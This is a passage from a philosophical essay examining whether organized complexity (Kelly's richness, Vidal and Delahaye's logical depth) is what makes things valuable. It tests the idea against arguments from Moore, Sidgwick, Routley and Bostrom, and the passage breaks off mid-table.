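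Kelly gives no way to quantify this, but a crude count shows how the repair works. Let variety be the number of distinct terms, and let unity be 1 divided by the number of statements needed to generate the list. The Fibonacci list has 16 distinct terms and needs three statements, two for the starting numbers and one for the rule, so its richness is 16 × 1/3, or about 5.3. A list of 17 distinct random numbers needs 17 statements, so its richness is 1. A list of 17 ones has one distinct term and needs one statement, so its richness is also 1.

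The same crude count also makes ordinary counting richer than the Fibonacci sequence, a result Kelly would be unlikely to welcome. The whole numbers from 1 to 17 need only a starting number and the rule "add one", so their richness is 17/2, or 8.5. A better measure of variety might rank the Fibonacci sequence higher, but until someone supplies one, much of the theory's content depends on what its users already find rich.

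In practice, Kelly relies on judgement about which rules really explain something. James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man* changes its style from chapter to chapter, and Kelly thinks readers accept this because they sense a rule that the language matures as the hero does. Every page may also contain at least ten e's, but this doesn't unify the novel because it played no part in making the book what it is. If every word began with p, a reader would rightly suspect a rule. The object's actual history is irrelevant, however. Kelly says the *Mona Lisa* would still be rich if it had popped into existence by chance.

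For living things, the rule is roughly that an organism has a part if the part helps it survive and reproduce in its environment. Kelly admits that this rule is less simple than it looks, because the environment brings in a lot of physics and chemistry. To compare species, he cites Gregory Mikkelson's suggestion that the number of cell types can serve as a proxy for richness. Humans have more cell types than most other species, and perhaps more than all of them. But this number measures only the variety in the formula, not the unity.

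Kelly thinks ecosystems are less unified than organisms but have the added variety of many species. Losing a species usually makes the biosphere poorer, and so does litter. He says a drink can in the Brazilian rainforest is as out of place as a Metallica guitar solo in the *Ode to Joy*. This view doesn't settle what to do in a particular case, since a less diverse ecosystem may be better if it is more unified, and the value of timber may sometimes outweigh the loss of a forest.

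### Vidal and Delahaye's ethics of depth

Vidal and Delahaye want an ethics that any intelligent agent could adopt, including robots and extraterrestrials. They look for it in mathematics rather than in human judgements of richness, which other agents might not share. They take final value to be organized complexity and measure it by logical depth, the running time of the shortest program that produces an object.

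Vidal and Delahaye first reject measures based on energy. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures complexity by how much energy flows through each gram of a system, but by that measure a painting has no complexity, because no energy flows through it. The energy used to make a thing is also a poor measure, because an aluminium ingot takes a great deal of energy to produce but is very simple. Logical depth, the time an object's shortest program takes to produce it, avoids these results. They think it also reflects two things people already care about. The shortest program corresponds to scientists' preference for simple explanations, and a long running time corresponds to how hard the object would be to rebuild.

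They derive three imperatives from this value. The first is to preserve organized complexity that already exists. People who protect endangered species, restore monuments or back up their files are following it. Sometimes it is enough to preserve a thing's function. For example, nobody needs to keep using vacuum-tube computers when newer machines can perform the same operations.

The next imperative is to augment organized complexity, which raises the question of where the increase should go. Vidal and Delahaye list five possible goals and do not choose between them. Suppose that a policy could leave two regions with depths of 10 and 2, or with depths of 6 and 5. The goals then give different advice:

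| Goal | What to maximize | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Global | The depth of everything taken together | Depends on how much the regions have in common |
| Additive | The sum of the depths | 10 and 2 (12 against 11) |
| Egalitarian | The lowest depth | 6 and 5 (5 against 2) |
| Elitist | The highest depth | 10 and 2 (10 against 6) |
| Nashian | The product of the depths | 6 and 5 (30 against 20) |

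They note that people who want to maximize happiness have to make the same choice. But an unequal distribution of happiness leaves some people worse off than others, and they may have a complaint, whereas it is hard to see who could complain if one galaxy is less complex than another.

The last imperative is to recursively promote whatever preserves and augments organized complexity. A composer who writes a piece of music creates something complex. Recording the piece makes it less likely to disappear, founding a music library protects the recording, and supporting a government that funds libraries protects the library. A library's security system may be quite simple, but it has value because it helps preserve complex things.

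Vidal and Delahaye suggest that a utilitarian framework could replace human happiness with the growth of organized complexity as its utility function, the quantity that right actions increase. Happiness would then matter for its effects. They point out that pleasure and pain evolved to keep organisms alive, that stress reduces fertility, and that happy people build up skills and relationships. On their account, hurting someone is bad because it makes the person less effective or damages their structure. This explains why torture is usually wrong, but it gives no direct reason to relieve pain that has no lasting effect.

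They acknowledge that if totalitarian states were better than democracies at preserving and creating complexity, people should prefer totalitarian states, though they believe democracies do this better. They also acknowledge that their ethics, applied strictly, would value a genius above an average person. They avoid this conclusion by saying that equal rights are more compatible with democracy and make society more efficient. This defends equality only as a means, so the defense would fail in a society where inequality produced more complexity. They also accept that the digits of π are deep, and they count Bitcoin's transaction record as a practical example of depth with final value.

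They reply to the objection that many people prefer simple things by saying that a person's tastes can differ from their values. Someone might rather read an airport thriller than a prize-winning novel, but still save the novel if only one could survive. They also don't see it as a problem that nobody can compute logical depth exactly, because the same is true of Kolmogorov complexity, and researchers make good use of approximations to that.

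Vidal and Delahaye also mention a weaker, descriptive use of their idea, in which depth would help explain why people and other agents value what they do, without implying that they are right to. A psychologist could accept this and still believe that only happiness is good. Much of Vidal and Delahaye's evidence, such as the care people take of old buildings and rare species, supports the descriptive reading at least as well as the ethical one.

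### Complexity with a function

Kelly's richness and logical depth can both be high in a structure that does nothing. A more recent proposal is that value lies in complex specified information, an improbable arrangement that meets independent requirements and can do something as a result. A gene is an example, because only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences of its length would produce a working protein, and chemistry determines which ones do.

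Defenders of the proposal think such information is at least part of what makes life valuable. They compare it with knowledge, moral goodness and beauty, all of which come in degrees and are rare among the possibilities. There are many more ways to arrange notes badly than well, and many more ways to arrange molecules into something dead than into something alive. Functions also come with standards of correctness. A heart that fails to pump blood is a bad heart, just as a fallacious argument is a bad argument.

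The comparison shows that functions have standards, but a thing can meet the standard for its function without being good. The malaria parasite's system for switching genes works very well. Few of the ways to assemble a landmine's parts produce a working mine, and a mine functions correctly when it explodes.

In 1973 the chemist Leslie Orgel wrote that living things show "specified complexity", unlike crystals, which are too simple, and random mixtures of long molecules, which are complex but not specified. In the 1990s William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, developed the idea into an argument that some features of organisms must come from a designer. Most biologists rejected this argument because natural selection can build complex structures gradually. The claim about value doesn't depend on Dembski's argument, because a gene has the same function whether selection or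 a designer produced it.

### Why philosophers want such a theory

People call symphonies, species, friends and scientific theories good, though these things seem to have little in common. Kelly thinks they all seem good in themselves because they are, and that they share richness. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good, has to say that the others matter because they cause pleasure. Kelly objects that this explains the evidence away. He also applies his view to scientists' preference for simple theories that explain a lot, which hedonists rarely try to explain.

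Kelly also argues more generally for looking for a single value. Suppose that knowledge is twice as good as pleasure, and pleasure twice as good as beauty. Someone who believes in several basic values has to accept these ratios as brute facts. If all three contained different amounts of one property, those amounts would explain the ratios, just as we can compare the weights of two bodies because both have mass. He points out that physicists once recognized many separate forces and made much of their progress by unifying them.

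Hurka sees no reason why the facts about value should fit an ideal of austerity. He agrees that a theory should unify values where it can, but not by ignoring values that seem compelling. Kelly's argument from ratios is also open to doubt, since a haircut can cost twice as much as a sack of potatoes although they share no ingredient. Their prices depend on what people will pay. Values might be comparable similarly, by how strongly it makes sense to care about each thing. And the physicists Kelly admires could use experiments to find out when a proposed unification had failed.

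The other main attraction of these theories is that they don't depend on human interests. Vidal and Delahaye complain that an ethics centred on humans cannot settle whether it would be wrong to annihilate a newly discovered planet full of life. A hedonist could object on behalf of any animals there that feel pleasure, but would have no such objection if the planet had only forests and microbes. Theories of richness or depth can value the forests in their own right, and can also value a whole ecosystem, which has no feelings or interests of its own.

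Someone could get the same result by adding ecosystems to a list of separate values. Kelly thinks such a list would persuade only people who already cared about ecosystems, whereas a single theory can start from values that a sceptic shares. This helps persuade people who already love complexity in novels or in their friends. But a sceptic who values friends for their kindness can agree that a swamp is extremely rich and still see no reason to save it.

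### Machine successors

If complexity is good wherever it occurs, humans have no special claim to be the ones who produce it. Vidal and Delahaye address their ethics to intelligent machines as well as to people, though they do not argue that machines should replace people. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, comes closer to welcoming such a replacement. He expects humans to lose their place as the crown of creation, and he finds beauty in being a small part of a process that leads the universe from lower to higher complexity. He thinks consciousness arises as a by-product when a learning system compresses its experience, so he does not treat it as a separate ingredient that machines might lack.

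Schmidhuber describes a trend he admires but doesn't show that each step along it is an improvement. Even if logical depth is the measure of value, the case for replacing humans is incomplete. A machine that learns from human writing can quickly acquire some of the depth that culture has built up, because copying is fast. But most of what evolution has put into bodies, brains and forests has never been written down. If machines replaced all of these, that depth would be lost, and by the slow growth law it would take a very long time to make anything like it again.

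## Whether the match between complexity and value shows that they are the same

Whether the loss of the world's forests and brains would itself be a loss of final value depends on whether complexity is good for its own sake. The main evidence that it is comes from how closely complexity and value seem to match. The argument has three premises:

1. The things people judge valuable are complex, and those they judge more valuable seem to be more complex.
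2. If things share a property that rises and falls with their value, something must explain the match.
3. The best explanation is that this property makes the things valuable.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. A doctor uses it when she concludes from a rash, a fever and a cough that a child has measles. Kelly thinks value theorists are in the same position as scientists. He writes that if love, beauty, freedom, knowledge, ecosystems, people and happiness all appear good in themselves, "then they must all share some value-giving property".

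That "must" is too strong, because things can share a property that has nothing to do with their value. Nearly everything on Kelly's list has so far depended on carbon, and nobody thinks carbon makes a friendship good. But carbon doesn't rise and fall with value, and Kelly thinks richness does. In his best example, people value a mineral less than a plant, a plant less than a worm, and so on through a mouse and a bear to a human, and he says they would rank them in the same order for complexity. He calls this correlation "powerful evidence" that richness is what people value in living things.

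### How close the match is

There are 720 ways to order six things, so two unrelated rankings would rarely agree completely. But complexity is not the only property that fits Kelly's ranking. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, a mouse has about 70 million and a human has about 86 billion, with bears between mice and humans. Someone who thought that only minds matter could therefore rank the four animals just as Kelly does. The number of cell types, which Kelly accepts as a stand-in for richness, may fit less well. Mammals have much the same cell types, so the number hardly differs between a mouse and a bear.

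Kelly also picked the examples. His evidence from art comes from Aristotle, Horace, Coleridge and other writers who praised unity in variety, mostly with good art in mind. To find out how reliably unity in variety goes with quality, someone would also have to look at varied, tightly unified works that nobody reads any more. Kelly admits that few works reach the ideal, and that even the greatest contain filler the author could have replaced without harm.

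Kelly says that knowledge, love, virtue and a certain kind of happiness are all rich, and that our sense of which are better corresponds to our sense of which are richer. He relies on the same people's intuitions for both. If people call a friendship rich partly because they think it is a good one, the two judgments will correspond whether or not richness makes anything good. A fairer test would draw things at random from a long list, then have one group of people rate their value and a separate group rate their complexity, using a definition settled beforehand.

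Kelly did not settle his definition beforehand either. When he found that unity times variety measured nothing, he turned to another set of value judgements, namely theorists' preference for simple theories that explain a lot. He built this preference into the definition of richness, then described his theory as "almost an exact account of the values core to good theorizing". He had used the same judgements to design the theory, so that fit is not new evidence. The researchers who chose a brain-complexity cut-off to suit 150 people had a similar problem, which they addressed by testing the cut-off on new patients.

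It can be reasonable to revise a definition along the way. Early thermometers had to agree roughly with what felt hot and cold. Physicists later came to trust the instruments over the feelings, and rightly, because temperature readings predicted when things would melt, boil or expand. Kelly revises his definition on the grounds that if a single property lies behind all value, the right theory has to fit every kind of value judgement. But the match was supposed to help establish that there is such a property. He then applies the revised definition to animals and ecosystems, which is a partial test, but one that is hard to fail because nobody can calculate how rich an animal is.

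### Whether the match needs explaining

Kelly has a separate argument that if complexity and value do match, something must explain the match. It starts from the philosopher Graham Oddie's principle that a state of affairs merits a desire whose strength is proportional to its value. We can compare the strengths of any two desires, so we can compare any two values, and Kelly takes this as a sign that the values share a property.

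But Oddie's principle already provides a common scale, as money does for haircuts and potatoes. A pluralist, who believes in several basic values, can say that friendship and knowledge both merit strong desires, but for different reasons.

Kelly replies that pluralism is unstable, because anyone who accepts it will keep suspecting that there is a deeper unity to find. He thinks that giving up the search is justified only after trying hard and failing, and that philosophers have seriously explored only a handful of single-value theories. However, they have had plenty of time to explore more. *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism* counts Hegel, Bentham and Mill among the many philosophers who assumed that there is one basic value, and says that pluralism became the dominant view only fairly recently. Kelly can still answer that most of these philosophers considered only human-centred candidates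 for the basic value, such as pleasure and reason.

Some correlations need no shared explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) discusses an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries. Years with a high sea level therefore tend to be years with expensive bread, although neither affects the other and they have no common cause that we know of. Any two quantities that increase over time will be correlated in this way. Complexity and the number of valuable things have both grown over the history of life, so their correlation may also have no shared explanation. Kelly's ranking avoids this problem because it compares things that exist at the same time.

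### Holding mind and welfare fixed

The most likely rival explanation is that evolution, learning and culture produce both complexity and minds, and that what matters is the welfare of those minds, meaning how well their lives go for them. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach worked out what a correlation should look like if it comes from a common cause.

One of Reichenbach's examples is a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is bad on one night in ten. Each actor has an 80 percent chance of falling ill after bad food and a 10 percent chance after good food, so each is ill 17 percent of the time. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill about 2.9 percent of the time (0.17 × 0.17), but in fact both are ill 7.3 percent of the time. On bad-food nights, both fall ill 64 percent of the time, which is 0.8 × 0.8.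 So someone who already knows that the food was bad learns nothing more about whether the leading lady is ill from hearing that the leading man is. Reichenbach's term for this is that the food "screens off" one illness from the other.

The same comparison is possible for complexity and value. A hypothetical survey asks people which of 200 things are very valuable. Half of the things have minds that are faring well, and half have no minds. The table gives two possible results, both invented.

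| Kind of thing | Complexity | Number of things | Very valuable, result A | Very valuable, result B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind faring well | High | 80 | 72 (90%) | 68 (85%) |
| Mind faring well | Low | 20 | 18 (90%) | 14 (70%) |
| No mind | High | 20 | 2 (10%) | 6 (30%) |
| No mind | Low | 80 | 8 (10%) | 12 (15%) |
| All | High | 100 | 74 (74%) | 74 (74%) |
| All | Low | 100 | 26 (26%) | 26 (26%) |

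In both results, people call 74 percent of the complex things very valuable and only 26 percent of the simple ones. In result A, this difference disappears when we compare only things with minds, or only things without them, so complexity does not predict value once we account for mind and welfare. We should expect this if complexity is only an indicator of value. In result B, complex things keep a lead of 15 percentage points in each group, which suggests that complexity adds value of its own.

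Even result B would not establish Kelly's claim that complexity alone makes things good. If that claim were true, equally complex things should be equally valuable whether or not they have minds. But in result B, people call 85 percent of the complex things with minds very valuable, and only 30 percent of those without minds. This fits the more modest view that complexity is one of several properties that make things valuable.

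A statistician might object that if complex brains produce minds, holding mind fixed leaves out some of the good that complexity does. That would be a bad way to decide whether complex brains are worth having. But the value that complexity has by producing minds is instrumental, so anyone asking about final value has to set it aside.

Result B could also appear even if complexity had no final value. A shrimp and a chimpanzee might both count as having minds that are faring well, but if more complex animals have fuller lives, complexity will correlate with value among things with minds even though only the lives matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that a common cause with many levels may screen off its effects from each other, while dividing it into two classes does not. A second common cause can also leave a correlation in place. For example, people might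 value both forests and brains partly because each took so long to form.

The most informative things in the table are the complex ones without minds and the simple ones with minds, and there are only 20 of each. Kelly's ranking includes a similar comparison, between minerals and plants. As far as anyone knows, neither has a mind, yet people value plants more. This somewhat supports his view, but plants also feed people and give them pleasure, so the comparison doesn't hold welfare fixed.

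The common-cause explanation is therefore at least as good as Kelly's. Both accept the same biology, and each adds a claim about what is good, so neither is clearly simpler. A more sceptical explanation draws on Gilbert Harman's argument, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*, that a proton helps explain why a physicist believes there is one in a cloud chamber, whereas upbringing and psychology are enough to explain moral beliefs. If Harman is right, the ranking of species is evidence about the people who made it and not about the value of worms and bears. The ranking would then not support the claim that only welfare matters either.

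### Moore on Herbert Spencer

G. E. Moore criticized an earlier argument of this kind, by the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who applied evolution to ethics. Spencer thought of evolution as a change from uniformity to coherent variety, so by "more evolved" he meant something close to "more complex". However, Moore's criticism is about evolution and doesn't mention complexity as such.

In *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore complains that Spencer argues at length that some conduct is more evolved, then writes as if he had shown it to be better. Darwin's theory doesn't show this either, because it explains which species survive, not which deserve to. If the earth grew colder and a species we think far lower than our own outlived us, the theory would explain that equally well.

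Moore also finds a quite different view in Spencer, that life is good only if it brings more pleasure than pain. On this view, Moore writes, "Degree of evolution can at most be a criterion of ethical value", and it is a criterion only if the more evolved is always, on the whole, the pleasanter. Later in the chapter he says that a person can hold without fallacy that the more evolved is "a criterion, because a concomitant, of the better". A concomitant accompanies something else, so this is much the same as calling the more evolved an indicator of the better.

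He also sees no fallacy in thinking that the more evolved is in fact better. But he says that discovering in which respects it is better would take a long and painful investigation, because evolution can be progress on the whole without every change being an improvement.

Moore uses a comparison much like the one in the table to show that Spencer was inconsistent. Spencer implied that if two quantities of life contained equal pleasure, the larger would be better. But if pleasure is the only good, the extra life should make no difference. Spencer must therefore have been treating the quantity of life, or the degree of evolution, as good in itself.

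Moore doubted that evolution would be much use even as a criterion. He thought that once we knew which things were good, and how good, we would hardly need it to tell us how to get the most of them. This underrates indicators, since doctors can be certain that a patient's consciousness matters and still need a measure of brain complexity to find out whether the patient is conscious. But Moore was right to warn that evolution in Spencer's sense is "only a temporary historical process". He says the same natural laws would produce a development from higher to lower under different conditions, so a criterion that worked in the past might not work in the future.

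### The open-question argument

If "better" simply meant "more evolved", Spencer would have had no gap to fill between them. Moore's open-question argument is meant to rule out definitions of this kind. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he says that for any proposed definition of "good", it still makes sense to ask whether something that fits it is good. If "good" meant "having organized complexity", asking whether an organized, complex thing is good would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But someone who knows exactly how complex the malaria parasite is can still sensibly ask whether it is good.

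The argument is only about meaning. Moore compares "good" with "yellow". All yellow things produce a certain kind of vibration in light, but people don't mean that vibration when they call a lemon yellow. Similarly, he says, all good things may share some other property, and ethics aims to discover such properties. Organized complexity could therefore be the only property that makes things good, even though "good" doesn't mean "complex". Kelly explicitly allows for this when he says that the property behind all value might be goodness itself or might just be the only thing that is good.

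The argument may not refute even the bolder claim that goodness and complexity are the same property. Before modern chemistry, someone who understood the word "water" could sensibly have asked whether water was H₂O, even though it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers think moral words work similarly, though this is controversial. Chemists had evidence that water was H₂O because they could split it into hydrogen and oxygen and make it again from the two gases. Nobody has an experiment like that for goodness, so defenders of complexity have to rely on the match between complexity and value.

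William Frankena objected in 1939 that what Moore called the naturalistic fallacy isn't a fallacy. Someone who says that a forest is good because it is richly organized has made no error in logic, but has left out the premise that whatever is richly organized is good. Moore's argument stops anyone from making this premise true by definition, but doesn't refute it.

### Explaining away rival values

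The common-cause explanation says that people value forests and symphonies only because complexity usually accompanies happiness. Defenders of complexity can fairly reply that hedonists have long treated rivals to pleasure this way, a strategy Kelly objects to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato has Socrates use it to defend pleasure in the *Protagoras*, arguing that people who condemn the pleasures of food, drink and sex object only to their consequences.

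In the classic hedonist version of the argument, Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* claims that people praise beauty, freedom and knowledge roughly in proportion to the pleasure these produce. Sidgwick says that knowledge impresses people most once it has proved useful, and that both sides in the dispute of his time over experiments on live animals argued about benefits and harms. He also asks how anyone could weigh truth against beauty or freedom without a common standard, and reports finding no serious alternative to happiness. Kelly also argues from a match and from the need for a common standard, but arrives at richness instead. We can't use such arguments to choose between happiness and richness unless someone shows that one fits better.

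Kelly has to say that pleasure is good only so far as it is rich, and he also has to explain why pain is bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism*, Shelly Kagan has argued that a theory of well-being needs a theory of ill-being. A hedonist can simply add that pain is bad. But on Kelly's view, a thing with no richness is only worthless, not bad, and it is hard to see how agony could have less richness than none.

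To explain a judgement away, one should give another reason why people might make it and predict how it changes when the supposed sign and the real good no longer occur together. In *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore objects that Sidgwick's proportion holds only when one counts all the consequences of a thing. To find out what people value as an end, he says, we should consider pleasant states by themselves and ask whether the more pleasant ones always seem better. If they don't, we should ask whether this is only because people expect the less pleasant ones to lead to more pleasure later. Moore thought most people would answer no to both questions.

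We can apply the same procedure to complexity by asking people to suppose that a forest will never affect anyone's welfare, and then asking whether its complexity still matters to them. If it no longer does, the hedonist has explained their original judgement. If it does, the hedonist can still reply, as Sidgwick does, that people are happier when they pursue truth and beauty for their own sakes than when they aim directly at happiness. We should then expect people to care about such things as ends even if only happiness is good.

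This is plausible, but it means that the judgement's survival is weak evidence for either side. How strongly people care about different complex things would be better evidence. If their concern is a habit they formed because complexity used to go with welfare, it should be stronger for complex things that have done people good, such as music and clever friends, than for equally complex things that have not, such as an obscure slime mould. If people are responding to complexity itself, they should care about the slime mould just as much once they understand how complex it is.

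Kelly would similarly have to show that when two pleasures are equally intense, people value the richer one more, and that richness accounts for how bad they think a pain is. Clean comparisons are rare in nature, because the creatures with the most complex brains also tend to be the ones whose welfare people care about most.

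## Cases in which complexity and value come apart

Thought experiments can separate complexity from welfare more cleanly than natural cases do. Some vary complexity while the same minds exist and fare equally well, which tests whether complexity matters in itself. Others change how well the minds fare but keep complexity fixed, to test whether complexity is the only thing that matters. Some of these cases are so remote from ordinary life that people may reasonably distrust their judgements about them.

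Kelly thinks that richness alone makes things good, so a single pair of equally rich things with different values would refute that view. Someone who thinks complexity is one good among several can accept any number of such pairs. This second view would be in doubt only if extra complexity made no difference to value when everything else was equal.

### Complexity with nobody there

Sidgwick wrote that no one would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. In *Hedonism*, Moore disagrees. He imagines a world with everything people most admire on earth, such as mountains, rivers, trees and sunsets, so well proportioned that nothing clashes. He then imagines the ugliest world possible, which is "simply one heap of filth". Nobody has ever lived in either world or ever will. Moore still thinks it better that the beautiful one should exist, and that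 people would have a duty to bring it about if they could achieve nothing better. He grants that in any real choice the effects on conscious beings would come first, but he needs only one imaginable case to refute Sidgwick.

Moore's comparison is about beauty, and his worlds may not differ much in complexity. A real heap of filth would be full of bacteria and moulds that evolved over billions of years, so it could easily have more logical depth than a mountain range at sunset. A cleaner test would compare two planets that no conscious creature will ever see, one forested and one of bare rock. Many people would prefer that the forested one existed, though perhaps only weakly.

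Moore himself later weakened his claim. In *The Ideal*, another chapter of the same book, he calls the value of unseen beauty "so small as to be negligible" compared with that of being conscious of it. *The Last Man* (Lamb, 2018) quotes two further concessions. In 1912 Moore wrote that nothing seems to be good in itself unless it contains some feeling and some other form of consciousness, and in 1942 he said that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having an experience.

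The philosopher Richard Routley proposed a similar thought experiment in 1973, apparently without noticing Moore's. In it, the last man alive kills every animal and plant he can, perhaps painlessly. Routley was attacking a principle he found throughout Western ethics, that people may do as they wish if they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man obeys this principle, but Routley thought the man was plainly acting wrongly.

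Some people may condemn the last man only because he seems to enjoy destruction. Routley also described a large population of last people made infertile by radiation. They humanely exterminate the wild animals, empty the seas of fish and turn the forests into quarries and plantations. Routley thought that they behave badly too, even if they have good reasons, such as keeping everyone too busy to worry about extinction.

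As Lamb points out, Routley's original paper drew no conclusion about final value. His examples show at most that the principle of freedom is false. They also don't hold welfare fixed, since an animal that dies painlessly may still lose a good life. To test whether complexity itself has value, the example should have the last man destroy only things without minds, such as trees and fungi.

In another Australian example, this one without animals, Stanley Benn imagined that humanity was certain to perish next Christmas Day. He suggested that anyone who cared about art would also regret it if some outstanding works perished at the same time. Lamb doubts that many people share this reaction. Don Mannison asked what anyone could say to those who don't, since a survey would show how people respond but not which response is right.

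A defender's best answer is that complexity explains why it seems wrong to destroy either a forest or a painting, since the two have little else in common. This has some force, but forests and great paintings are also beautiful and irreplaceable, so the last man thought experiment doesn't favor complexity over those explanations.

In a more extreme case, from *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an advanced society full of structures far more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but without any being that is conscious or whose welfare matters morally. He compares it to a Disneyland with no children. Most people would see replacing the present world with this society as a catastrophe, though it would be a great improvement if complexity were the only good.

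One reply is that such intelligent structures would surely be conscious. Perhaps they would, but someone who needs this reply already accepts that the society would be worth little without consciousness. A better reply is that a thing can be good without being good for anyone. A defender of complexity's value can agree with Bostrom that nobody benefits from the society's achievements and still find them magnificent. This position is consistent, and it may appeal to someone who prefers the unseen forest to the bare rock. But a defender who thinks only complexity matters must also say that the empty society is better than ours, which is much harder to believe.

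### Deep objects that seem worthless

Vidal and Delahaye count the first million digits of π as deep, but hardly anyone thinks a file of these digits is good for its own sake. People admire π for the theorems about it, which would be just as admirable if nobody had calculated the 700,000th digit. Few of the people who condemn the last man for burning the forest would mind if he deleted the file.

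The best reply is that the digits aren't very deep. Bennett's definition also takes into account programs that are nearly the shortest, and one of these can use a fast formula to compute a million digits in about a second on an ordinary laptop. Vidal and Delahaye make a similar point about prime numbers. In the nineteenth century, tables of primes were important works that took great labour to compile. Now that computers can generate primes quickly, they think it makes sense to delete such tables to save space.

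This deals with π but not every calculation. Someone could run a pointless calculation with no known shortcut for a century and store the results. The file would probably be deep, but it would be as dull as the digits of π.

The Bitcoin blockchain, which stores transactions in a chain of blocks, is a real object of roughly this kind. To add a block, computers compete to find a number that passes a test. They combine each candidate with the block's contents and run the result through a scrambling function, and the candidate passes if the output is below a set limit. Nobody knows a better method than guessing, and success takes an enormous number of guesses. Each block also contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so a forger who changed an old transaction would have to redo the guessing for every block since.

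All this guessing probably makes the record deep. A fast program could list the winning numbers, but a shorter one could leave out part of each number and find it by repeating the search. Vidal and Delahaye note that the record's depth makes it nearly impossible to falsify, and they see this as a link between depth and intrinsic value.

Being hard to falsify has instrumental value because it lets strangers agree on who owns what. To test whether depth is also good for its own sake, suppose that two payment systems record the same transactions and serve the same people equally well. One relies on guessing, and the other on an honest bank with an ordinary ledger. The first record is much deeper. If depth has final value, the first system is better in that respect, but most people would see the guessing as a waste of electricity. The high price of a bitcoin doesn't show that depth has final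 value, since Vidal and Delahaye say that market value is generally not linked to organized complexity.

They can reply that logical depth is only a first approximation to organized complexity, and that a better measure might give the blockchain a low score. This reply is reasonable for anyone who values organized complexity under some other definition. But they chose depth partly because it is precise and doesn't depend on human judgement. If they drop it whenever it gives a high score to something worthless, they are using judgements of value to define complexity, as Kelly did with richness.

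### The sign problem

Two people could have equally complex experiences while one is overjoyed at meeting an old friend and the other is grieving for a friend who has died. Each remembers years of conversations, notices small details in the room and feels that everything belongs to a single situation. If complexity were all that mattered, the two experiences would be equally good, but the joy is good and the grief is painful.

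Kelly's theory doesn't allow for negative value, and switching to another measure of complexity doesn't help, because a program can't have a negative length or running time.

It is hard to deny that some experiences are bad. Rachels (1998) argues in *Hedonic Value* that severe pain gives the person who has it evidence that it is bad in some way. Nagel (1986) holds in *Pleasure and Pain* that people need no prior desire or justification to recoil from pain, and that nobody considering the matter from a detached standpoint can reasonably refuse to endorse the sufferer's judgement. People who are not hedonists can agree that pain is bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore thought that pleasure by itself was at most a very minor good but that pain was a very great evil.

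Surgery is a more ordinary example of the same problem. A patient who woke during an operation and felt the scalpel would presumably have a more complex brain response than one who stayed unconscious. Suppose the operation goes equally well either way and the patient will remember nothing. If complexity were the only good, using the anaesthetic would be worse than letting the patient wake.

Neither Vidal and Delahaye's appeal to damage nor Nozick's appeal to a destructive aim works here, because the pain leaves no damage and has no aim.

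A more promising but incomplete answer is that agony makes experience poorer. Severe pain often crowds out everything else, until a person can barely think or notice their surroundings, which may be part of what makes torture so terrible. But dreamless sleep is poorer still, and people in agony would gladly fall asleep. The answer also doesn't explain why grief is bad, since grief can bring a whole friendship to mind.

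A defender could instead let an experience's valence decide whether its value is positive or negative, and let complexity decide the size:

value = valence × complexity

If valence is +1 for the joy and −1 for the grief, and both have a complexity of 5, the joy is worth +5 and the grief −5. This avoids the absurd results and implies, perhaps correctly, that a rich grief is worse than a simple one. But on this view complexity is no longer good in itself, because it makes bad experiences worse.

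### Simple goods

Someone lying in a warm bath after a long walk may have nothing much on their mind. Their contentment seems good without needing to be complex. Rachels thinks that all pleasant experiences are good in some way, which would include the simplest ones.

The complexity of a contented bather's brain, with its tens of billions of neurons, may explain why the bather can feel anything at all, but it doesn't explain why a contented hour is better than an indifferent one. The bather has the same neurons when the water goes cold. To explain the difference in value, a defender would have to find a difference in complexity between the two experiences themselves, and the contented one might well be the simpler.

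Plato gives defenders a better argument. In a passage of the *Philebus* that Moore quotes in *Hedonism*, Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would accept a whole life of the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says he would, and that he would need nothing else. Socrates replies that without intelligence, memory or true opinion, he wouldn't know that he was pleased or remember that he ever had been. Socrates calls this the life of an oyster, and Protarchus has no answer.

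The passage makes a life of simple pleasure seem inadequate, as a defender of complexity would expect. Moore instead concludes that consciousness of pleasure must be part of what is good. An oyster also lacks memory and knowledge, which someone could value without valuing complexity. And even if Protarchus would be worse off living the oyster's life, because he would have to give up his mind, a little of the oyster's pleasure may still be better than nothing. If so, value requires no more complexity than feeling does.

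Simple works of art raise a similar difficulty. Vidal and Delahaye reply that a minimalist work may have little complexity in isolation, but that its depth may lie in the new relations it establishes with the world. That may be true of a plain black canvas that overturned people's ideas about painting. But any pebble also has endless relations to the world, so they would need to explain which relations count. If the important ones are those that a viewer grasps and finds illuminating, then the viewer's experience explains much of the work's value.

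### Duplicates

If a library owns two identical copies of a novel, a program can generate the text once and then print it twice. The two copies together are therefore hardly deeper than one. If LD is logical depth and A is the novel,

LD(A + A) ≈ LD(A), whereas LD(A) + LD(A) = 2 × LD(A)

Vidal and Delahaye's "global" goal is to maximize the quantity on the left, and their "additive" goal is to maximize the one on the right. The global goal makes sense for books. Vidal and Delahaye say destroying one of a hundred copies is less serious than destroying the last one, and they similarly give special importance to the members of an endangered species.

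The same advice is disturbing when applied to people. Suppose a happy life has a depth of 100, and someone on a distant planet lives either an identical life or a different, miserable one with the same depth. Any two people share nearly all of their evolutionary history, so a program could generate that history once for both. In this invented example, the two different lives together have a depth of only 105.

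| Lives that exist | Global goal | Additive goal |
|---|---|---|
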